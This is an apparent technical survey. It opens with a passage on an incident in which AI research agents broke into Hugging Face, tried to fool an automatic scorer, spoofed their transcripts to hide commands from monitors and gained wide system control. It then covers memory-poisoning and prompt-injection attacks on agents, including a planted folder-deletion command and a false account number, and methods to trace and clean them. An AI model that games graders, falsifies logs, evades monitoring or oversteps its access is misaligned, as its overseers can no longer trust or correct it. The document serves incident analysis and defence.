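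Some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack. A second review by a model from another developer would have been useful.

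OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their evidence includes 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A model tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer, but it also tagged 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other runs. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers write that they had no time to inspect these labels carefully and that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Their reading is plausible, and many agents did believe their tasks were impossible, but the percentages are rough.

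METR says a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could remove confidential information from the published text, although the reviewers say any other removal that mattered to their conclusions is noted in the report.

### Missing and altered records

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets. Wijk and colleagues estimate they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board from 7 to 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before the server replacement on 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the reviewers saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July.

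The transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. The reviewers had to estimate those times, and they tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could find the exact time. Sharif's log format requires a timestamp on every record, which would have made the estimates unnecessary.

A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but couldn't identify it. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the agents stopped.

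The agents also altered some of the records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so some of them worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain clear examples. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious trials, but their search missed some, including one by the agent that had started the board, and careful tampering would be harder to spot.

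OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. Both could be true if the monitors read some other record, but OpenAI doesn't say so. A gateway that logs an agent's tool calls might not have helped, because it could have recorded the same false command and output. Detecting the substitution requires a second record from the machine that runs the command.

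Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained wide control over the systems around it the day before. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and saw no attempt succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### What each company shut down and rebuilt

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The agents' access, and the weaknesses that had let them in | ExploitGym on 19–20 July, then the research model and models derived from it |
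| Removed or disabled | Removed the attacker's footholds in its clusters (groups of connected machines) | Disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Revoked | The affected credentials, followed by a wider replacement as a precaution | Agents' credentials on 5 July; affected credentials again from 19 July |
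| Reinstalled or rebuilt | The compromised machines | The machines it knew to be compromised; it also started a full rebuild of the cluster, the database and the storage |

OpenAI also removed the package server from its research environment, which closed off that message board. Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with the model family had stopped, and it had locked away the files. On 29 July, it found one more version of the model still running and shut it down.

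Hugging Face reported no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test.

Both accounts leave out details that another company would want before copying the procedure. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say how many machines it rebuilt or how it checked them afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say when it finished its rebuild, or whether it restored any old data and, if so, how it checked that data first. On 19 July the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI began revoking affected credentials that day, but the technical report doesn't say whether it replaced all 956.

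### Changes to monitoring

Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so a slow weekend response may have been part of the problem, although the company doesn't say this.

OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It wants the monitor to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test.

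The company is also adding traps that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and sensors on the machines themselves, which could help expose false transcripts. It plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as grounds for escalation. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time might still miss such coordination, because a single message about a software bug can look harmless until someone sees the hundreds of replies.

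According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned its searches after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor raises. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a low false alarm rate could result in pages all night, and the 30-minute rule would then stop a lot of harmless work.

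## Tracing an incident back to the content that started it

Suppose a colleague checks the accounts assistant's $40,000 payment draft on day 20 and notices that the account number is wrong. The company needs to correct the draft and also find out where the number came from, because other false details from the same source may be in the assistant's memory. An analyst has to work backwards from the draft to the entry point.

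Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins trace an incident to its source with a provenance graph. *Minos* (2026), which describes a system for automating this work, defines the graph as G = (V, E). The nodes V are items such as programs and files, and the edges E are causal links between them, such as one program starting another or opening a file. To trace a suspicious file, the investigator follows the edges backwards to the program that wrote it, then to whatever started that program.

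An agent's log gives the order of events, but the order alone doesn't show that a web page caused the note that followed it. Memory makes this harder because cause and effect can be weeks apart. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, calls a poisoned memory a "long-horizon provenance failure".

### From a log entry to a line of code

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) addresses the difficulty of tracing an incident from a trajectory log, which describes an agent's work in general terms, such as planning or searching a knowledge base (a collection of documents that the agent can consult). The paper defines the entry point as the function call in the program's code that first brought in the malicious content, and one step in the log can correspond to many function calls.

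Cai and colleagues' main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that gathers information and writes reports. A user asked whether Nvidia's share price was going up and received a report with false information, although the program's other reports were correct. The model might have made something up, or someone might have manipulated a web page or poisoned the knowledge base. Cai and colleagues write that the log was enough to narrow the cause to the knowledge base, though they don't explain how. But the log didn't record function calls, so it couldn't show which call had loaded the false content.

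The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Matching log messages to the code reduced these to 1,518, which would still take hours to check by hand. To understand one of them, `loader.load()`, the analyst had to find out what `loader` was, look at each type of file it could open and work out what the surrounding function was for.

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten this search. It works in five steps:

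1. The program's developers label the functions that deal directly with a source of information. A source can be external, such as a user, a web page or the language model, or internal, such as memory. In the five programs they tested, between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions received a label.
2. Origin follows the data that each call returns from variable to variable through the code, without running the program. Programmers call this static taint analysis.
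3. Using the labels and a set of rules, Origin sorts the functions into regions according to their job: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling prompts. Functions that do none of these go into a region for unknowns.
4. The analyst asks whether data can flow from one region to another, and Origin returns a graph of the functions along the way.
5. The analyst picks a likely start and end from the graph, and Origin lists the possible routes between them.

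For the GPT-Researcher incident, the analyst's first query was:

```
CHECK (PK DEPENDS_ON RR) AND (PA DEPENDS_ON PK)
```

The RR region recalls stored information, PK ("prompt kitchen") assembles prompts, and PA plans and acts. The query therefore searches for stored information that reaches a prompt and then influences an action. It returned 135 functions.

The false information was in a PDF, so the analyst searched for function names containing "write" and found the one that creates PDFs. Three functions in RR looked like possible starting points: one loaded documents from a local file, one from a cloud file and one from the computer's working memory. The user had said that the knowledge base was stored locally, which pointed to `loader.load()`. A second query returned four routes from that call to the PDF, including the one the false content had taken.

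This identifies a line of code, but the user needs to know which document to delete. If the log records which file the line opened, the analyst can name the document. If it doesn't, the analyst can only tell the developers where to add a log entry for next time. In this incident, the attacker had also changed the document directly on the disk, so the program's code couldn't show how the attacker had reached it.

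### Eight incidents in five programs

Cai and colleagues tried Origin on eight incidents.

| Program | Its job | Where the malicious content entered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Writes research reports | A web search result; a knowledge-base document |
| Quivr | Answers questions using stored documents | A chat message; an uploaded file; a web page |
| aider | Helps programmers write code | A code file |
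| MetaGPT | Has several agents develop software together | A specification file |
| SWE-agent | Fixes reported software problems | A GitHub issue |

Each of the eight searches ended with a single candidate, which was the correct function call. Five incidents took two queries and three took four. The first query in each search cut the part of the graph that needed inspection by 64% to 94%.

For comparison, three existing code-analysis tools, Joern, CodeQL and Pysa, confirmed the route in only one of 24 attempts, even though they were given the correct start and end points. The one success was Pysa's on MetaGPT, and Pysa needed to report only one function on the route to pass. Attempts often failed because a program wrote data to a file or database and read it back later. This is a serious weakness for investigating memory poisoning, because persistent memory works the same way.

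The results are promising, but the researchers used their own tool on attacks where they could check the answers. They recruited four people to test the labelling step but none to test a whole investigation, so it isn't clear how well an analyst new to Origin would do.

One of the Quivr incidents resembles the one involving the accounts assistant. An attacker compromised a website that the user trusted, and the user added a page from it to a knowledge base. Days later, Quivr gave manipulated answers based on that page. The analyst used two queries to trace an answer back to the knowledge base and two more to trace the stored content back to the web. The program stored and retrieved the page in separate runs, so the analyst had to connect the two traces. This was possible because the log showed that both runs had used the same knowledge base.

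Origin is meant for programs whose code decides the order of the main steps, so it wouldn't help much with the accounts assistant. In agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, the language model chooses the next tool as it goes, and Cai and colleagues leave these agents to future research. SWE-agent also chooses its tools in a loop, but Origin could trace that incident because the malicious GitHub issue arrived before the loop began and the damage came after it ended. For an agent that chooses its own tools, the analyst needs a detailed record of each session.

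### A deletion command stored as a maintenance rule

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, turn such records into a graph. They call it Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the parts of a product. For an agent system S, they write it as

B_S = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the edges, and α the extra information attached to them, such as where a piece of content came from and whether a user confirmed an action.

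Some nodes stand for things that exist before a session starts: the model, its prompts, tools and skills, and long-term memory. Others stand for what happens during a session, including outside input, the agent's goal, context and reasoning, its decisions and actions, and the resulting observations. Li and colleagues divide the edges into four families.

| Family of edges | Example | What the example means |
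|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | `loads_tool` | The agent has a certain tool |
| Runtime evolution | `flows_to` | One state in a session leads to another |
| Cross-layer binding | `reads_from`, `writes_to` | The agent reads or changes its long-term memory |
| Cross-agent propagation | `sends_to` | One agent passes content to another |

The edges for reading and writing memory are especially useful for tracing poison because they can connect one session to another.

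Li and colleagues tested the graph on an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5. The attacker took a command that deletes the agent's workspace folder and presented it as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook the rule for a user preference and saved it. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and ran the command, which deleted the folder.

The researchers number the two phases in the order of the attack. An analyst who starts from the missing folder would take them in reverse:

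```
Phase 2, tool misuse:
deleted folder <- shell tool <- action <- decision
  <- reasoning <- context <- memory entry

Phase 1, memory poisoning:
memory entry <- write action <- decision
  <- reasoning <- context <- outside input
```

In phase 2, the audit starts at the call to the shell tool, finds the deletion command in the call's input and traces the command back to the retrieved memory. In phase 1, it starts where the agent saved that memory and traces the command back to the attacker's input, so the memory entry links the two traces.

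Each search follows a rule with four parts, R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩. The search begins at v_entry, follows P_back towards the origin and P_fwd towards the consequences, and checks the conditions in C before declaring an attack. Despite its name, v_entry is often a symptom, such as the call to the shell tool, rather than the entry point.

The test is a useful demonstration, but it doesn't show how reliable the method is. Li and colleagues staged four attack scenarios that matched the categories their rules were written to find, and they report no error rates. The deletion command was also easy to trace because the same text appeared in the memory and in the tool's input, whereas a paraphrased instruction would be harder to match.

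The graph also needed more than ordinary logs, so the researchers added code to OpenClaw to record how it assembled each prompt. They warn that the graph will have gaps if the software doesn't log this step, or doesn't log memory reads and writes.

### From the payment draft to the web page

For the accounts assistant, the analyst can trace the false number by hand if the log has the extra memory fields. These are the records for each link, with invented identifiers:

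| Link to establish | Record needed | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The draft came from the assistant | `d20-003`, tool call | The assistant entered account number 40718826 |
| The number came from the supplier summary | `d20-002`, memory retrieval | The text of the summary that reached the model |
| The summary came from the original note | `d08-006`, memory write | `note-17` is listed under `derived_from` |
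| The note came from the web page | `d01-004`, memory write | The source is record `d01-003` |
| The page contained the number | `d01-003`, tool response | The page's address and saved text |

The analyst first has to find the right tool call. *AgentTracer* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing prompt injections through logs, does this by matching both the operation and its target. It ignores failed calls, which is sensible here too, because if the assistant's first attempt to save the draft had timed out, the analyst would want the later call that created it.

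The identifiers connect the records, and the account number helps confirm each connection. The number should appear in the draft, the retrieved text, the summary, the note and the page. The analyst should also check that it doesn't appear anywhere else that could explain the draft, such as in the employee's request on day 20. If the assistant had read five pages before writing the note, the analyst could search the saved text of all five to find which contained the number.

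The trace shouldn't stop at the summary, because someone who looked only at days 8 and 20 might conclude that the assistant had made a mistake while tidying its notes. Both `note-17` and the summary contain the number, so the analyst also needs the retrieval record to know whether the assistant received the note or the summary.

### The same trace without the retrieval record

Now suppose `d20-002` is missing because the software put the summary straight into the prompt without calling a tool. The log for day 20 then goes from the employee's request to a draft with an account number that appears nowhere earlier in the session's log. The trace breaks between the draft and the summary. The records from days 1 and 8 still exist, but nothing in the log connects them to the payment.

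The analyst can work around the gap by searching the stored text of memory writes for 40718826, which would find the writes from day 1 and day 8. An eight-digit number is unlikely to match by chance, so the matches would be strong circumstantial evidence that the payment detail came from memory. They wouldn't show whether the assistant received the note, the summary or both. The search would be much less useful for a planted preference such as "pay this supplier quickly", which contains no distinctive detail.

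The analyst can also load a copy of the memory as it was before day 20 and repeat the search with the employee's original request. If the search returns the summary, that supports the analyst's explanation. But the result on day 20 might have been different if someone has since updated the search software or rebuilt its index.

### What a logged retrieval proves

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied how this gap affects the evidence. In most of the experiments, an attacker planted a rule that made the agent email information to the attacker's address. Some agents could get the address only by calling a memory tool, which left a log entry, while others received it directly in their prompt.

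| How the agent received the address | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with a logged retrieval beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Only through a logged memory tool | 289 | 289 |
| In the prompt, GPT-4.1 | 21 | 7 |
| In the prompt, GPT-4o | 19 | 5 |
| In the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 2 |

The 289 attacks came from eight groups of tests on four models, and two of the groups used document sharing instead of email. Leong acknowledges that the result is close to true by definition, since an agent that can learn an address only from a logged tool has to use that tool. Leong had set a standard in advance of ruling out an exception rate above 10%, but none of the eight groups covered enough separate scenarios to meet it.

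The result leads to a condition that a company can check in its own system. The log is guaranteed to contain a retrieval only if

for every path π from the stored content to the action, there is a retrieval r on π with observable(r) = 1

where observable(r) = 1 means that the retrieval left a log entry. A single unlogged route from memory to the prompt is enough to break the guarantee.

Even when the condition holds, a log of tool names and times shows only that a retrieval came before an action, not that the agent used what it retrieved. In the 12 GPT cases with a logged retrieval, the address was in the prompt, and the agents had mostly looked up unrelated facts.

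An agent can also receive the same information from two sources. In a later experiment, Leong put the address in the prompt and encouraged the agent to check its memory. When the memory also contained the address, Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved it in all 108 trials. An analyst who saw only the retrieval record might wrongly conclude that memory was the agent's only source.

Recording the content of each call helps trace an incident to its source. Leong found that many agents saved something to memory before sending the attacker's email, but the original log didn't show what they had saved. Leong repeated the test with the content logged and confirmed that the agent had saved the attacker's information in all 37 successful attacks that showed this pattern.

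Companies can also log retrievals that don't go through a tool. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines record types for retrieval and memory operations, according to Leong. Using them would give the analyst a record like `d20-002` even when the software adds memories to the prompt automatically.

### Why the pattern failed as an alarm

Leong also tested a rule that treats a retrieval followed by an email as a sign of attack. The rule seemed to work well at first. In sessions with a poisoned memory, it caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of the 601 sessions in which the attack failed.

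That test contained no ordinary sessions. A harmless agent that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to them produces the same pattern. In tests with 13 models, the false positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If one session in a hundred is an attack, only about 3.85% of the alarms would point to real attacks, even at the lowest of these rates.

A more complex classifier didn't solve the problem. It used 19 features of each session, but the 2,520 sessions in its dataset contained only 22 distinct combinations of them. A simple table of those combinations performed just as well, so the classifier's high score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

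Checking the recipient didn't help enough either, because a rule that looked for external recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company. Combining this rule with the retrieval pattern still flagged 45%. Leong therefore withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter. An analyst who already knows that something went wrong can still use the pattern to decide which memories to inspect.

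### When the entry point can't be found

The company can cancel the draft and remove the false number before finishing the trace, but it still needs to know when the number arrived. Old copies of the memory can narrow this down. If the number is missing from a copy made before day 1 but present in one from day 7, the assistant saved it during that week. The analyst can list every page, email and file that the assistant read in that time. However, an attacker could have planted something else earlier, such as a preference for the website that supplied the false number, so an older copy without the number isn't necessarily safe.

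Sometimes a trace ends inside the system, for example at a note with no recorded source. According to *AgentTracer*, a trace that doesn't reach an outside resource isn't enough to establish a prompt injection. If the note contains a wrong number, an employee may have entered it, the model may have invented it, or another program may have edited the file. An edit by another program is more likely if the file's hash changed without a matching log entry.

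If the system logs every route from memory to the model, a missing retrieval record is good evidence that the number came from somewhere else, such as the employee's request or another tool. It is very weak evidence if the software can add memories to the prompt without logging them.

The analyst's report should make these differences clear. With `d20-002` missing, the analyst can accurately write that the false number was in the assistant's memory from day 1 and in the payment draft on day 20, and that memory was the likely source. The evidence doesn't establish that the summary caused the payment.

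If the company doesn't know which page supplied the account number, it needs to check everything the assistant saved around that time, including entries that look harmless, because the same page may have supplied other false details. The assistant could also revisit the page and save the number again after someone has cleaned its memory. Until the company finds the source, a person should confirm every new or changed bank detail with the supplier before the assistant can use it.

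## Deleting poisoned memories: the MemAudit experiments

Even if a company can't trace a bad payment to its source, it can test the agent's memories by removing one at a time, repeating the request and checking whether the agent still makes the mistake. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea for finding and deleting poisoned memories after an agent has done something harmful.

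MemAudit starts from one or more harmful events. Each event consists of a request q\*, the agent's harmful answer or action y\*, and the set of memories R\* that the agent retrieved. If nobody logged R\*, the auditor can reconstruct it by rerunning the search. MemAudit then gives every memory two scores.

### The influence score and the structural score

The influence score measures how much harm disappears when the agent runs without a given memory:

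CMIS(m_i) = h(q\*, y\*) − h(q\*, f(q\*, R(q\*, M \ {m_i})))

Here M is the whole memory, M \ {m_i} is the same memory without item m_i, R is the search and f is the agent. The function h is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 for a harmless one. A memory scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm and 0 if the agent does the same harmful thing without it. If there are several harmful events, MemAudit adds up each memory's scores across them. It replays an event only for the memories retrieved in it, so an event with five retrieved memories takes five replays.

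The structural score doesn't need a replay. It treats the memory store as a graph, with each memory linked to others on similar subjects:

CAS(m_i) = Σ w(m_i, m_j) · sim(m_i, m_j)

The sum runs over the neighbours of m_i. Here sim is the similarity of two memories, and w is higher when a small language model judges that they contradict each other. The idea is that genuine memories usually agree with their neighbours and poisoned ones often don't. Because this score covers the whole store, it can pick out a poisoned memory that played no part in the known incident.

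MemAudit scales both scores and combines them:

DS(m_i) = α · CMIS(m_i) + (1 − α) · CAS(m_i)

Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6, which gives influence slightly more weight. They rank all the memories by DS before deleting those at the top, so removing one memory can't change the replays for another.

### An example with four memories

Suppose the accounts assistant has only four notes on the supplier and hasn't yet written its summary. Unlike in the original example, one note contains the real account number, from an old invoice. The assistant retrieves all four and drafts a payment to the false account.

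The notes with the two account numbers contradict each other (w = 0.8, similarity 0.9), so each gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The notes on payment terms disagree mildly (w = 0.3, similarity 0.6), so each gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Dividing by the largest value scales these to 1 and 0.25.

| Memory | Influence | Structure, scaled | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. False account number, from the web page | 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.00 |
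| B. Real account number, from the invoice | 0 | 1 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| C. Supplier expects payment within 30 days | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| D. March invoice was due within 14 days | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The structural score can't distinguish A from B, because a contradiction counts equally against both notes. The replay shows that A is the poisoned one, since the assistant uses the real account number once A is removed. But if the company deletes the two highest-ranked memories instead of only the first, it also loses the real number.

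### Attack success before and after deletion

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user gets an agent to store falsehoods by asking it misleading questions. In the first test, an agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the poisoned memories caused it to shift the answer label whenever a question contained the word "food". In the second, an agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the poisoned memories caused it to steer anyone who wanted a toothbrush to a particular DenTek product. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the memory in the first test and 15% in the second.

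The experiments compared MemAudit with deleting memories at random, deleting the most frequently retrieved memories, and deleting those that most contradicted their neighbours. Each method removed the same number of memories. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Test and model | Before | Random | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
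| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 74.0% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.0% |

Neither score does nearly as well alone. For GPT-4o on the questions, the attack still worked 32% of the time with only the influence score and 46% with only the structure score. The result also depends heavily on α. The attack never worked at 0.6, but it worked 34% of the time at 0.4 and 29% at 0.8. A company repairing a real agent doesn't know which memories are poisoned, so it couldn't tune α by checking the answers.

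The definition of harm gives the auditor in the experiments another advantage. Tan and colleagues write that the auditor doesn't know what the attacker wants, but h checks for the attacker's shifted labels and for a completed purchase of the DenTek product. A real auditor would first have to notice that something was wrong with the toothbrush. Noticing harm is fairly easy with the accounts assistant, because any payment to an account other than the supplier's counts as harm.

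### How many good memories are lost

Tan and colleagues don't report how many memories MemAudit deleted or how many of those were genuine. The question-answering test gives some indirect reassurance. It counts an attack as successful whenever the agent gets an attacked question wrong, so a success rate of zero means that enough genuine memories survived for the agent to answer those questions correctly. The test doesn't measure what happened to memories on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may delete useful ones.

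Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for a simpler kind of repair in *MemSecBench*. They gave poisoned OpenClaw and Hermes agents a neutral prompt that asked them to repair their memory but didn't identify the bad entry. A repair counted as successful only if the poison was gone and every required genuine memory remained. Repairs succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases, and replacing an agent's native memory with another system changed the rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points. In one of their examples, a temporary instruction for paying a supplier expires on 30 June, but the agent saves it without the date and sends a July payment to an obsolete account.

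MemAudit also deletes whole entries, so it couldn't remove the false line from the accounts assistant's supplier summary and keep the rest.

### Where MemAudit stops working

Tan and colleagues raised the share of poisoned memories until the method failed.

| Test | Share of memory poisoned | Attack success after MemAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Up to 20% | 0% |
| Questions | 25% | 40–70% |
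| Questions | 50% | 90–100% |
| Shopping | Up to 15% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 80–87% |
| Shopping | 63% | 97–100% |

For DeepSeek-V3 at 20%, these tests give 0% where the main results give 10%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The tests also use the same "before" figure for every density, so it isn't clear whether MemAudit still helped a little in the heavily poisoned stores.

The drop is steep, so an attacker who can already plant 20 poisoned entries in a store with 80 genuine memories may need only a few more. Those 20 entries make up 20% of the store, and 27 would make up about 25%. Tan and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as rollback, for stores above the limit.

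The share of poisoned entries across the whole store may also be a poor guide, because the few entries on a particular subject could all be poisoned. The accounts assistant might have thousands of notes, but the only two that mention this supplier's bank account are both false.

### When several memories can each cause the harm

Suppose the assistant retrieves both the original note and the supplier summary on day 20. If the company removes the note and replays the request, the assistant copies the false number from the summary. If the company removes the summary instead, the assistant copies the number from the note. The harm is still 1 in both replays, so both memories get an influence score of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a harmless note about the supplier's opening hours.

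The replay can also hide the problem because, when MemAudit removes a memory and searches again, a poisoned entry that narrowly missed the first selection may take its place.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that this blind spot follows from removing one item at a time. They let v(S) be how well the agent does a task with a set of memories S. If memories i and j are interchangeable and either one lowers performance by Δ, then

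v(S) = u(S without i and j) − Δ if S contains i or j, and v(S) = u(S) otherwise

where u is the performance without either of them. Removing only i or only j from the full set changes nothing.

Their remedy is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit or blame among members of a group. It is calculated by adding the memories in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. In half the orders, the note comes before the summary and is assigned the full −Δ, while the summary adds no further harm. In the other half, the reverse happens. Each therefore gets −Δ/2, which correctly marks both as harmful.

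This takes more work because five memories have 32 possible subsets, while single removals need only five replays, so *MeClear* samples some of the orders. It restored correct performance in 82.3% of its test tasks, compared with 56.8% for removing one memory at a time. However, it hides memories only for the current request and leaves the store unchanged, since a memory that harms one task may help with another. Each copy's share of the blame also shrinks as copies accumulate. With ten interchangeable false notes, each would get only −Δ/10, which is harder to tell from random variation between runs.

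Many copies of a false memory also weaken the structural score, because they agree with each other. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that defences which look for unusual entries, including MemAudit, fail when an attacker plants so many similar forgeries that they no longer look unusual. The agent can also add copies without the attacker's help, as the accounts assistant did when it tidied its notes on day 8 and made a second copy of the false number.

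### DREAM: weakening memories instead of deleting them

A later method, DREAM, doesn't need a harmful event to trigger it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, designed it for systems that store each memory as a list of numbers representing its meaning. DREAM gives every memory a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the memory's search score by that weight. A memory with a weight near 0 stays in the store, but the agent hardly ever retrieves it.

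To find suspicious memories, DREAM adds a little random noise to each list of numbers and measures how the memory responds. The measure combines its similarity to the original, its position relative to the average memory, and what the researchers call semantic coherence. Memories that score well below average become suspects, and their weight w falls at each round:

w(t+1) = w(t) · exp(−λ), with λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c)

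Here s is a memory's suspicion score, and c reflects how often that memory has contributed to successful tasks. With the researchers' settings for a health-records agent (λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10), a memory with s = 0.5 and c = 0 has λ = 2.4, so one round cuts its weight from 1 to about 0.09. Memories that stay stable and useful regain weight.

In the health-records test, Liu and colleagues used AgentPoison, an attack whose planted memories are retrieved when a question contains a trigger phrase. DREAM cut attack success on GPT-5.4-mini from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 71% to 85%. Against MINJA, success fell from 91% to 1.6%. But in a general-knowledge test with MINJA, 12% of attacks still succeeded against DREAM, while a language model that screened the retrieved memories stopped every attack.

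The noise test may not detect poison in general. DREAM calculates semantic coherence directly from the first measure, similarity to the original, so it isn't a separate check on meaning. The method can also be erratic as λ₀ changes. In the health-records test, attack success was 2% with λ₀ at 0.6, 99% at 0.7 and 0.8, and below 1% at 0.9.

A false account number would be a difficult case. Its list of numbers would probably look much like a real one's, so noise would reveal little. The formula also protects memories that seem useful. If payments to the false account go through and the system counts them as successes, c rises and the false number fades more slowly.

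### DriftGuard: rewriting memories before the agent acts

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use replays in *DriftGuard*, but only to train a model in advance. For each memory in a training run, they return the agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice, once with the original memory and once with a version rewritten to remove anything harmful. They do this three times and record by majority vote whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or made a failed task succeed.

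A 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict those four results from the information available to the agent before it acts. Once trained, it scores every retrieved memory on all four and uses the highest score as the memory's risk. If the risk passes a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before it reaches the agent. Pan and colleagues describe changing only what the agent receives, so the poisoned original presumably stays in the store.

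MemAudit explains the need for replays with the example of an airline-booking agent. One of the agent's memories looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the second memory prevents the theft.

In tests with three kinds of attack on three sets of tasks, DriftGuard cut attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%. The agents also completed more tasks. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, while testing every memory by live replay took roughly 20 times as long.

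DriftGuard did less well at picking out individual memories in the attacks that Dash and colleagues had collected. With a GPT-5.6 Luna agent, about 4.1% of the memories were harmful. At a setting that flagged 10% of the harmless memories, DriftGuard caught 55% of the harmful ones, so only about 19% of the flagged memories would have been harmful. A false alarm does less harm here than in MemAudit because DriftGuard rewrites the memory instead of deleting it. But when the researchers set the threshold so low that it rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed.

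Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training changes one memory at a time and so misses interactions. If two notes contain the same false number, rewriting one makes no difference, so the model learns that the note is harmless. The method can still work against multiple poisoned memories. One attack planted three per task, and DriftGuard held it to about 5–6%, perhaps because those memories contained explicit hijacking instructions. A plain account number contains no such instruction, so the rewriting model would need some other cue to treat it as suspect.

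| | MemAudit | DREAM | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After a harmful event | In rounds between tasks | Before each action |
| How it finds poison | Replays and contradictions | Random noise | A model trained on earlier replays |
| What it does | Deletes the memory | Makes retrieval less likely | Rewrites the retrieved text |
| Main difficulty | Several copies of the same poison | Unpredictable settings | Needs examples of attacks for training |

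The attack success rates aren't directly comparable, because the three teams used different agents, models and attacks.

### The case for cleaning

Deleting only the poisoned memories keeps the rest of what the agent has learned. Suppose an assistant has saved ten memories a day for six months, and five of its 1,800 entries are poisoned. Deleting those five keeps more than 99.7% of its memory, including corrections and preferences that employees may not remember giving. Restoring a snapshot from before the attack could discard months of memories, and starting with an empty memory would discard everything.

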